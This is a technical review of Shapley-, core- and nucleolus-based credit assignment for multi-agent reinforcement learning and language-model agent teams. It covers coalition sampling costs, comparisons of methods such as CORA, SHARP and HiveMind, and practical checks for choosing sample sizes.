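- In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, several agents share the joints of one simulated body. CORA did best with a four-agent ant, a six-agent cheetah, a two-agent walker and a three-agent hopper, but HAPPO was slightly better with a two-agent cheetah.
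- The revision adds StarCraft battles and Google Research Football, where the tasks include easy and hard counterattacks and rewards are rare. In football, CORA had higher returns and steadier training than the comparison methods.

These results are good across very different tasks, but CORA differs from MAPPO in several ways at once. It has two additional critics, averages over teammates' actions and divides the advantage among agents according to the core. Computing Shapley credits from the same coalition values would show how much the core itself contributes. The two-agent tasks are particularly weak evidence for the core, since the Shapley and core rules give the same credits whenever the core is empty.

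### Two tests of coalition sampling

Ji and colleagues tested sampling in a differential game with five agents, each choosing one number. Five agents form 30 coalitions besides the empty one and the whole team. They trained CORA with 10, 15, 20 or 25 of these coalitions, five times for each sample size. Larger samples generally performed better, mostly early in training, but samples of 10 or 15 were still competitive.

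Even the smallest sample was a third of the coalitions, which for thirty agents would be about 358 million. The game is also a fairly easy test because its reward surface is smooth. When agents explore in small steps, their effects on the reward nearly add up, so much about the unsampled coalitions can be inferred from the sampled ones. A task that gives no reward until particular agents cooperate would be a harder test.

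The second test involved no training. Ji and colleagues generated random coalition values for seven agents, solved the program with samples of different sizes and compared the results with the full solution over 20 trials. They measured three things:

| Measure | Meaning | Effect of sampling fewer coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Violation ratio | Share of all coalition conditions that the credits violate | Rises slightly |
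| Objective gap | Percentage difference from the full program's minimum | Stays small |
| Computing time | Average time to solve the program | Falls substantially |

These results support using sampling to solve the program quickly. But a policy update uses the credits, and none of the three measures compares them with the credits from the full program. When the core is empty, the slack can make up most of the objective, so two solutions can have similar objective values but divide the credit differently. The random values also limit the results, because real teams often have a few coalitions that matter far more than the rest.

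### Half the coalitions is still too many

By default, the revised CORA samples 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 coalitions for n agents, about half of the total, so the work still grows exponentially with n. With eight agents, it samples 127 coalitions per time step. With two critics and the K = 64 replacement draws used for StarCraft, each time step takes 127 × 64 × 2 = 16,256 critic evaluations, and a batch of 1,000 steps takes about 16 million.

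| Agents | Default number of coalitions | Critic evaluations per time step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1,920 |
| 8 | 127 | 16,256 |
| 10 | 511 | 65,408 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 67 million |
| 30 | 537 million | 69 billion |

A graphics processor can handle the first few rows because it evaluates many inputs at once. For thirty agents, the default sample size is too large, so the sample size can no longer grow in proportion to the number of coalitions. Under the scenario bound with δ = Δ = 0.05, about 790 coalitions are enough for thirty agents, which means roughly 101,000 evaluations per step. The quadratic critic described earlier would remove the factor of 64 and reduce this to about 1,580, but it would ignore interactions among three or more agents.

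### Credits based on the nucleolus

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the nucleolus, a single allocation inside the least core, to assign credit in tasks with several subtasks. The aim is for agents to split into small groups, each working on one subtask, and to regroup as the situation changes.

The method gives each agent a network that learns values for that agent's actions, and these values serve as the agent's credit. A second network estimates what a coalition can achieve from the state and its members' actions, with placeholders for the other agents' actions. A coalition's deficit is its highest estimated value minus the sum of its members' values.

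In theory, the method sorts the deficits of all 2ⁿ coalitions and minimises them in order. The training algorithm uses only the largest deficit, which it multiplies by an adjustable weight and adds to the learning target. Its objective is therefore the least core, not the nucleolus. Suppose that agents 2 and 3 can earn 6 only by working together and agent 1 adds nothing. The credits (0, 3, 3) and (0, 6, 0) both have a largest deficit of 0, so the training algorithm does not favour either, although only the first is the nucleolus.

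The formula for the adjustable weight also appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, the weight falls when a coalition receives less credit than its value, but the penalty should get stronger in that case. If the agents' shares add up to 1, the convergence theorem allows a weight of at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For the common choice γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.01.

The coalition values have a problem similar to the one in SQDDPG. The loss compares the team's reward with the sum of the values of the groups the agents currently form. Because each group has no separate target, errors in one group's value can offset errors in another's.

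Yan and Procaccia show that approximating the nucleolus can take on the order of 2^{n/3} coalition values in the worst case. This result has little bearing on these experiments because it applies only to games with at least nine agents, and the largest teams here have eight, with only 256 coalitions. One could compute the exact nucleolus of the estimated values and check how close the learned credits come. For larger teams, the result rules out a sampling method that works in every game, so a true nucleolus method would have to rely on some structure in the task. Li, Cao and colleagues leave the computational demands to future work, and their pseudocode has no step that samples coalitions.

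The method still performed well. The table gives approximate final win rates in StarCraft, taken from the paper's description of its training curves. OW-QMIX is a variant of QMIX that gives some joint actions more weight in training.

| Map | Agents | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX | SHAQ | Nucleolus method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 85% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
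| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | At most 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | At most 40% | Nearly 100% | At most 40% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| corridor | 6 | 80% | At most 20% | At most 20% | At most 20% | Over 90% |

The largest lead was on 8m_vs_9m, where the method's win rate was 30 percentage points higher than the next best. In a task with eight predators and four prey, at least two predators had to work together to catch each prey. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance.

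Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the gains to agents forming small groups, and illustrate this with battles in which some units draw enemy fire while others attack. Good StarCraft players use the same tactic, and agents trained by other methods might learn it too. The paper doesn't show the corresponding battles for QMIX or VDN, so readers can't tell from the pictures whether the deficit term caused the grouping. Training the same networks without that term would test this more directly.

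## Language-model teams, where each coalition costs another run

The training methods described so far use a critic or another network to predict what a partial team achieves. Teams of language models usually have no such predictor, because their agents produce plans, search queries and code rather than choosing from a few actions. Often the only way to value a coalition is to run it, which requires model calls each time. The same coalition may also succeed on one run and fail on the next, and some workflows stop working when an agent is missing.

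Heuillet and colleagues faced the first two problems in 2021, when they estimated the Shapley values of trained agents by playing whole episodes with sampled coalitions. For three predators chasing a prey, they used 1,000 pairs of episodes per predator, and the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. This took 6,000 episodes, not many fewer than the 8,000 needed to run all eight coalitions 1,000 times each. Most of the episodes served to average out luck. The estimates were still informative in the apple-picking game Harvest, where one of six agents had a value near zero and the team earned about as much without it.

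### The price for a team of six

Leave-one-out credit, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), is the alternative to sampling coalitions that takes the least compute. It compares the full team only with the team missing agent i. Suppose six agents each make one model call per run, the full team has already run, and an empty team earns nothing. The last column covers a training batch of 100 questions with eight attempts at each.

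| Method | Coalitions to run | Model calls per attempt | Extra runs per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Five random orders | 25 | 75 | 20,000 |
| All coalitions | 62 | 186 | 49,600 |

Five random orders usually repeat some coalitions, so storing the results reduces 25 runs to about 20 on average.

Credit estimated from one run per coalition is very noisy. If the team succeeds half the time both with and without an agent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.71. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 runs of each team, or 1,400 runs to estimate credit for all six agents. A single pair of runs can be enough in training, as with sampled orders.

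The extra coalitions in a Shapley calculation also help average out luck. With six agents, nine rounds of leave-one-out take 63 runs, including nine of the full team, and running each nonempty coalition once takes the same number. If every coalition succeeds half the time, the standard error is 0.24 for each leave-one-out credit and 0.17 for each Shapley value.

### SHARP's reward with and without a worker

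In November 2025, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* still named the use of Shapley credit in training language-model teams as an open challenge. SHARP, a method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is one attempt. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers solve them by searching the web or running code. The same model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. An update works as follows:

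1. The team attempts each question eight times. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
2. For each worker, SHARP masks the worker's contribution and scores the attempt again. The worker's credit is the original reward minus the new one, so it is 1, 0 or −1.
3. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant λ.
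4. Each agent's total reward is 0.9 times the team reward, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.
5. SHARP normalises each agent's total rewards across the attempts and updates the model with a clipped rule similar to PPO's.

In one example, a worker correctly finds that 92% of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. When SHARP masks the worker's reply, the planner notes that the reply is missing and answers 85% from memory, so the worker's credit is 1. In another example, SHARP classes a worker as harmful after the worker reports that Virginia's governor in 1781 belonged to no formal party. The report is historically accurate but doesn't match the benchmark's answer, and more reruns wouldn't correct an error in the reward.

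The table compares SHARP with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a shared reward, and with a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. All three use the Qwen3-8B model, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
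| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline improvement of 14.05% over other multi-agent methods is measured against the average of four methods, one of them untrained. Compared with MATPO alone, the improvement is 5.7%. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% when only the planner received credit, to 48.00% when only the workers did, and to 50.76% when both did. With 200 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, so the ranking of these variants is uncertain.

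Calculating credit for every worker almost doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

### One marginal contribution is not a Shapley value

*Who Deserves the Reward?* calls SHARP's credit an approximation of the Shapley value. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes what appears to be the same method as Shapley sampling, with computation that grows combinatorially. But SHARP's formula only compares the full team with the team missing one worker, for each worker in turn. This is leave-one-out credit, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of workers.

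In the three-agent example, leave-one-out credit is (6, 0, 0), while the Shapley values are (4, 1, 1). As with COMA, the carriers get nothing because either could replace the other, and repeating the runs wouldn't change this. The leave-one-out credits add up to 6 only by coincidence, since if all three agents were essential, each would receive 6, for a total of 18.

If agent 1 is SHARP's planner, its credit is zero instead of 6, because the planner's credit is an average of the workers' credits and both of those are zero. Only the shared team reward then reinforces the successful attempt.

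After training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, so about 83% had zero credit. The paper suggests that much of this work could be redundant or neutral, and some of it probably is. But two workers who both find the same essential fact also get zero credit.

Zero credit for a replaceable agent is less of a problem in training than it looks. Ben-Gal and Tong prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) that leave-one-out credit has the same expected gradient as the shared reward, because the reward of the team without an agent doesn't depend on that agent's output. In the box example, agent 2 gets the full 6 for carrying when agent 3 stays out, and zero when agent 3 carries the box anyway. Over many attempts, these credits push agent 2 toward choices that raise the team's reward.

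Marginal contributions to smaller teams have no such guarantee if the absent agents are simply deleted, because training on those contributions partly prepares the agent for teams that will never run. Leave-one-out can therefore be a better training signal than a Shapley value measured by deletion. But it is a bad guide to which agents to remove, because removing both carriers would leave the team with no reward.

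SHARP doesn't fully meet the conditions of this proof, because the planner may choose later subtasks after reading a worker's reply. If the masked attempt keeps those subtasks, the reply still affects the reward that SHARP subtracts. The planner's credit is also biased upwards because it ignores negative worker credits. If a worker is useless and the two runs each succeed half the time independently, the planner still receives 0.25λ on average.

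Ben-Gal and Tong tested removal-based credit in teams where every agent proposes an answer and a router picks one. Removing an agent requires no rerun, because the candidate answers already exist and only the router's probabilities change. With nine agents, learning was faster with removal-based credit than with a shared reward, and it tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also trains agents with leave-one-out credit, but states that this is not a full Shapley estimate and can be biased when agents interact strongly.

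### Skipping runs that the workflow makes unnecessary

In many teams, information flows in one direction, which makes some coalitions impossible and others partly identical. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this structure to compute Shapley values for a seven-agent stock-trading team. Three analysts study the market, three more agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision.

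A coalition can trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. There are seven nonempty sets of analysts and seven of outlook agents, so 49 of the 128 coalitions can trade. Xia and colleagues set the value of the rest to zero without running them.

They also store each agent's output and reuse it whenever the same inputs recur. Running every coalition separately would take 448 model calls. With stored outputs, each of the three analysts needs one call, each of the three outlook agents needs seven, one for each set of analysts, and the trader needs one for each of the 49 coalitions. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls, and the Shapley values match those from the full calculation.

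This relies on an agent always giving the same output for the same input. If outputs vary, one unlucky analysis enters every coalition that includes that analyst, and running more coalitions doesn't average the error out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which divides credit between one agent's successive actions, has a rule that suits random outputs better. The rule reuses recorded steps until the rerun diverges from the original, then draws new ones. In a language-model team, this would mean rerunning only the agents that depend on the missing one.

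Every five trading days, HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value if that value is below a threshold. With these rewrites, the team had higher returns than with fixed prompts for all four stocks tested, in both a rising and a falling market. For Meta shares in the rising market, the return was 13.72% instead of 4.44%. The experiment didn't test rewriting a different agent's prompt, so the gain may come from the rewriting itself rather than from using Shapley values to choose the agent.

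Setting the value of broken coalitions to zero also gives a lot of credit to any agent the workflow can't run without. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of office, research and programming agents. Removing the orchestrator, which assigns the subtasks, lowered success by 0.16 to 0.34, measured by Shapley value. Giving the orchestrator a different language model had an effect of only −0.04 to +0.03, so the teams needed an orchestrator but the choice between the two models mattered little.

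If a workflow can't run without an agent, one can resample the agent's output from its current policy instead of deleting the output. This keeps the expected gradient correct, as does a critic that averages over current policies. But each resample takes a model call, plus new calls for all the agents that use the output.

### Leave-one-out compared with all coalitions

Lu and colleagues ran every coalition in teams of four to six agents and compared the resulting Shapley values with leave-one-out credit. The costs below are for 100 tasks in each of four team structures, with agents removed completely. The last column shows how closely the two rankings of agents agreed, where 1 means identical.

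| Benchmark | Leave-one-out | All coalitions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | $213 | $705 | 0.86 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | $44 | $145 | 0.60 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | $1,857 | $4,165 | 0.84 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | $625 | $1,354 | 0.98 |

Running all coalitions cost only 2.2 to 3.3 times as much as leave-one-out, although a team of six has 63 nonempty coalitions and leave-one-out needs seven runs. The difference was this small because small coalitions make fewer model calls and a coalition that can't run costs almost nothing.

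The two methods agree closely partly because many teams have one essential agent that both easily identify. In LiveCodeBench, only one agent can write code, so half of the coalitions score zero. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition, the correlation between the two methods on the other agents fell by 0.11 on average.

WorkBench has a real case like the two carriers, in which two agents both have the job of handling customer records and email, and the second adds nothing once the first is present. In the WorkBench team where agents communicate without an orchestrator, the rank correlation was only 0.10.

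Even so, the choice of ranking made little practical difference. Lu and colleagues removed or modified agents in the order each method gave and measured the team's success. Leave-one-out did worse than Shapley by 0.004 on average, compared with a typical success rate of 0.38. This is good evidence for using leave-one-out to rank agents, but training also depends on the size of each credit, which a ranking doesn't show.

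The choice of what to compare matters more. HiveMind's removal-based choice of which agent's prompt to improve led to a success rate of 44.2%. Choices based on comparing the team with and without the improved prompt led to higher success rates, 48.0% for leave-one-out and 49.1% for Shapley. The leave-one-out version used 79% fewer tokens than Shapley.

### Credit without rerunning the team

Some tasks allow exact coalition values without reruns. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained agents to find contradictions in a shared set of documents. The team's answer is the combined list of all its members' claims, so a coalition's value is the score of its members' claims alone. Eight agents require scoring at most 256 lists.

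If several members report the same contradiction, they share the credit, whereas leave-one-out would give them nothing. A false claim reduces only its author's credit. He and colleagues then pass half of each member's positive share to the members whose messages that member cited, and mix the result with the team reward. In the table, precision is the percentage of claims that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the fraction of contradictions found.

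| Training | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Team reward | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

A shared reward made the agents report too many false contradictions, and Shapley credit corrected this. With eight agents, though, F1 was only 0.6 points higher than without training. The experiment also has no leave-one-out comparison, so it is better evidence for individual credit than for averaging over coalitions. The coalition values are also inexact, because removing an agent's claims from the list doesn't remove the claims that others made because of its messages. Passing credit along citations only roughly corrects for this.

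Asking a language-model judge to predict how the team would do without an agent is much cheaper than a rerun, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions disagreed with the actual result in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Reruns also vary somewhat. When Lu and colleagues repeated them, the two rankings of coalitions had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.86.

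In *CANTANTE* (2026), a judge compares several real attempts at the same question, made with different settings for the agents, and scores each agent from −1 to +1. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), the agents estimate their own contributions and negotiate how to divide the reward, because measuring contributions directly is difficult. Neither method measures coalition values, so the credits are not guaranteed to approach Shapley values, however many attempts or rounds of negotiation are used.

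## Choosing the number of coalitions and checking the result

The right number of coalitions depends on the size of the team, the purpose of the credits and how much marginal contributions vary. A practitioner can settle these questions in five steps:

1. Count the evaluations that all coalitions would take, and evaluate them all if the budget allows it.
2. Otherwise, choose Shapley or core credit according to the question the credits should answer.
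3. Fix the probabilities for drawing coalitions, and test the code on a game with a known answer.
4. Measure the variance in a pilot run and set M.
5. Repeat the pilot and the checks during training, because the variance changes as the policies do.

### When to evaluate every coalition

For a team of 12 agents, the number of evaluations per time step varies widely:

| Method | Coalition values | With 16 policy samples | With 16 policy samples and two critics |
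|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 4,096 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Five random orders shared by all agents | 57 | 912 | 1,824 |
| Five separate subsets per agent | Up to 120 | Up to 1,920 | Up to 3,840 |
| Half of all coalitions (CORA's default) | 2,047 | 32,752 | 65,504 |
| Scenario bound for the core, δ = Δ = 0.05 | About 360 | About 5,800 | About 11,500 |

With 12 agents, each order passes through 11 coalitions between the empty set and the whole team, so five orders require 55 values plus those of the empty set and the whole team. Sampling subsets separately for each agent requires up to 120 values, because each agent needs five pairs of values, each pair comparing a coalition with and without that agent.

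The columns with policy samples assume that the system averages every coalition value over 16 sets of replacement actions. For Shapley credit, drawing one new set per order is better and reduces the cost of five orders to 61 evaluations. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found a similar advantage in games whose coalition values are averages over a dataset. Using one random data point per sampled coalition was much faster than computing each average in full, which was too slow to finish.

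Evaluating every coalition in a batch of 1,000 time steps requires 4.1 million critic evaluations if the critic can average over policies exactly, and 131 million with 16 policy samples and two critics. At ten million evaluations per second, this would take 0.4 or 13 seconds. If collecting the batch takes a minute, an extra 0.4 seconds is worthwhile to remove the sampling error, but 13 seconds is harder to justify.

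*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) divides credit for a language model's answer among parts of its prompt. Mohammadi computed exact Shapley values for eleven edits to a prompt, which took about 2,000 evaluations, but used sampling for the roughly 50 words of a whole prompt, which took tens of thousands.

### Which credit and which coalitions

Shapley credit is suited to measuring each agent's average contribution, and core credit to protecting promising subgroups. If the only aim is a less noisy training signal, neither may be needed, and it is sensible to try leave-one-out credit or an agent's contribution to the empty coalition first.

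In language-model teams, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that leave-one-out credit did better than sampled Shapley credit on the strictest measures, which count only the first one or three answers, and about equally well when the first ten counted. The paper attributes the gap to noise from sampling few orders and to the averaging itself, which spreads credit away from decisive moves. Sampling more orders would reduce the noise but not the effect of averaging.

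For Shapley credit, random orders with their reverses are a safe choice. With regression, one should draw the coalition's size uniformly and add each coalition's complement. Covert and Lee found that adding complements to Kernel SHAP cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14 on four datasets. Avoiding repeated coalitions also helps in small teams. Musco and Witter describe a widely used software library that evaluates all coalitions of a given size once the budget is large enough. For 12 agents, all coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 10 and 11 take 156 evaluations.

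A core sample should always include the 12 coalitions that leave out one agent, with the rest drawn by size first.

The three-agent example is a good test of the sampling code. Average Shapley credits should approach (4, 1, 1). If they approach (4.5, 1.5, 1.5), the code is giving every coalition the same probability.

### A pilot from raw draws to M

The three-agent example also shows how a pilot works, although a team with eight coalitions wouldn't need one. Suppose the pilot draws 20 random orders. One agent adds 6 in each order, and the raw draws record which one:

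1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in which it adds 6 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated credit | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sample variance | 8.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| True credit | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| True variance | 8 | 5 | 5 |

For training, M should be large enough that sampling adds little to the gradient's variance. In the earlier gradient example, Var(ψA) was 20 and E[ψ²] was 1. To add at most 10% to the variance, M must be at least 8.6 / (0.1 × 20) = 4.3, so five orders are enough.

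Reading off the credits at a single time step takes many more. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error is below a fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest credits. The number of orders needed is then about

M = (1/t²) × (σ / gap)²

where σ is the largest standard deviation of a marginal contribution. Here the gap is 3.9 − 0.9 = 3, so t = 0.1 requires 96 orders. The true values would give 89. Covert and Lee's suggested t = 0.01 would require about 9,600.

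This rule works poorly when all team members deserve similar credit, because the gap is then close to zero and the required number of orders becomes very large. A tolerance based on the average size of the credits works better for such teams.

A real pilot should cover many time steps, because the average of the sample variances over 100 steps is much more reliable than the sample variance at a single step. For 12 agents, 20 orders at each of 100 steps require about 22,000 coalition values, less than half the number needed for five orders at each step of a 1,000-step batch.

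Covert and Lee's early forecasts of M tended to be too high, so adding samples in rounds and recalculating makes sense. The software package *shapr* (2025) works this way. It estimates the variance by bootstrapping (resampling the coalitions already drawn) and applies the stopping rule to the median over many cases. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) also compares the largest standard error with the spread of the credits.

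A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality is useful only if the error it allows is small enough for the purpose. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) uses 50 orders to credit groups of participants in shared model training, and shows that this is more than enough for an error of 0.05. But the marginal contributions have a range of only 0.1, so the allowed error is half that range. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* suggests a few hundred orders for ranking language-model agents. For a team of six, it would be simpler to run all 62 coalitions other than the empty set and the whole team.

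### Six checks

| Check | What it detects | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the estimate with new draws at the same time steps | Sampling noise | Credits vary as much between repeats as between time steps |
| Compare the sum of the credits with v(N) (efficiency gap) | Wrong sampling probabilities or coding errors | Any gap with shared orders, or a nonzero average gap with separate draws |
| Compare with all coalitions on a small team | Errors in the signs and ranking of credits | Wrong signs for large credits, or a low rank correlation |
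| Test a core allocation on new coalitions | Missing constraints | Many violations, or a single large deficit |
| Include a dummy agent whose actions have no effect | Critic errors or missing core constraints | Average credit clearly different from zero |
| Include two interchangeable agents | A critic that treats identical agents differently | Different average credits over many steps |

For the first check, the sampling variance is half the average squared difference between two independent estimates of the same credit. With five orders, agent 1's sampling variance in the pilot is 8.6/5 = 1.7. If its estimates had a variance of 5 over time steps, about a third of that variance would be noise. A noise share near 100% is a warning sign, but it also occurs when an agent deserves the same credit at every step, so the noise should also be compared with the size of the credit.

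Randomness in the coalition values can also change the results. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado recommend measuring how much the ranking changes across repeats of the whole calculation, and testing with values that don't vary. In training, one can keep the values from varying by fixing the replacement actions while drawing new coalitions.

The efficiency gap is a good test for coin-flip sampling. In the three-agent example with five separate draws per agent, the average gap over 100 time steps has a standard error of about 0.2, so an excess of 1.5 is easy to detect. But as with SQDDPG's loss, a correct sum doesn't show that the individual credits are right. For regression and core credit, the constraint forces the gap to zero, so checking it tests only whether the solver worked.

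In a team of 12 agents, one can compute exact credits for the whole team and compare the sampled credits with them. Evaluating all 4,096 coalitions at 50 time steps takes 204,800 coalition values. Doing this once every 100 updates adds less than 4% to the number of evaluations needed to sample five orders. In a larger team, one can keep all but 12 agents in every coalition and compare the sampled and exact credits of those 12.

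Small credits will often have the wrong sign. With normally distributed errors, this happens 16% of the time when the true credit is one standard error from zero, and 2% of the time when it is two standard errors away. Mohammadi reports a standard error beside each sampled credit, so readers can easily spot the doubtful ones. In one prompt about flights, the label of the second flight had a credit of −0.95 with a standard error of 0.05. The word "costs" had a credit of 0.006 with a standard error of 0.02, so its sign is unknown.

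Comparing sampled credits with exact ones doesn't detect critic errors, because both use the same critic. Finding these errors requires running some coalitions in the environment, with the absent agents taking their substitute actions.

For core credit, if none of 300 new coalitions violates its constraint, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The worst deficit still matters, as the earlier example of the missed coalition {1,3} shows. Deficits are best calculated without allowing for the slack, which can hide them.

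A dummy agent's sampled Shapley credit should be exactly zero for any M if the replacement actions stay fixed within each order. A nonzero value points to an error in the critic. Interchangeable agents' sampled credits can differ at a single step. In the three-agent example with five orders, the difference between the two carriers' credits has a standard deviation of 1.5, but its average over 1,000 steps should be within about 0.1 of zero.

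### The fidelity score

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, combine the size of a credit and its noise in a fidelity score:

fᵢ = (|φᵢ| + ξ)² / Var(φ̂ᵢ)

A higher score means a more accurate estimate relative to the credit. The constant ξ, which is the tolerated absolute error ε₂ divided by the tolerated relative error ε₁, prevents agents with zero credit from always scoring zero. Doubling the number of orders doubles the score.

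In the three-agent example with ξ = 0, the scores are 2M for agent 1 and 0.2M for each carrier. The carriers' credits are therefore less reliable than agent 1's, although they have lower variance.

The lowest score f gives a guarantee for the whole team. If all agents share the same orders, every credit is within ε₁|φᵢ| + ε₂ of its true value with probability at least

1 − n / (ε₁² f)

Agents who add nothing then receive almost no credit, and interchangeable agents receive similar credit. An agent who contributes at least as much as another to every coalition can't receive much less credit than the other. For a relative error of 50% and 90% confidence, the three-agent example needs a lowest score of 120, which takes 600 orders. With the normal approximation, fewer than 100 orders are enough. The guarantee requires so many more because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution.

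In practice, the credit and the variance are both estimates, and a small sample can produce a falsely high score. If a carrier's draws are all zero, its score is infinite for any positive ξ. This still happens 3% of the time with 20 orders, the initial sample size in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments.

The constant ξ also has to suit the units of the credits. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.001 for values based on classifier accuracy. On one dataset, raising ξ to 0.01 changed the correlation between the score and the accuracy of the estimates from 0.68 to −0.19.

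One algorithm gives each new evaluation to the player with the lowest score. In a test on 50 training examples and a copy of each, it gave clearly different values to fewer of the identical pairs than the other methods did. Some of the other tests provide little evidence about sampling in large teams, because they had at most ten players. Ten players form only 1,024 coalitions, and the budget allowed 1,300 sampled marginal contributions.

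### A fair experiment

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes.

The choice of tasks can also decide the result. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data from 14 StarCraft maps, QMIX did better than VDN, but the difference disappeared on a selection of six of those maps. They recommend that the designers of a test environment fix the set of tasks.

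Their protocol also calls for ten training runs per method, 95% confidence intervals and the same tuning budget for every method. Ji and colleagues used five or eight runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two methods' average win rates has a standard error of 6.3 points with five runs each and 4.5 with ten. With either number of runs, a three-point lead would be little evidence that one method is better.

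A test of sampled credit needs several versions of the same system:

| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Shared reward, with the same critics | The benefit of individual credit |
| M = 1 | The benefit of taking more than one sample |
| M chosen from the pilot | The performance of the proposed method |
| All coalitions | The harm done by sampling error |
| Shapley and core credit from the same coalition values | The effect of the rule for dividing credit |

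If M = 1 performs as well as using all coalitions, a better sampling method can't improve the results much on that task.

All versions should use the same total computation, except the one with all coalitions, which can use more because it serves as a reference. If estimating credit takes 30% of the training time, the shared-reward version can use that time for about 43% more updates or for larger batches.

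Twelve agents make a good test team. Five orders cover at most 55 of the 4,094 coalitions between the empty set and the whole team, or about 1.3%, so sampling error can matter. Evaluating all 4,094 coalitions is still practical, at least with a fast critic. The tasks should include some that succeed only when particular agents cooperate.
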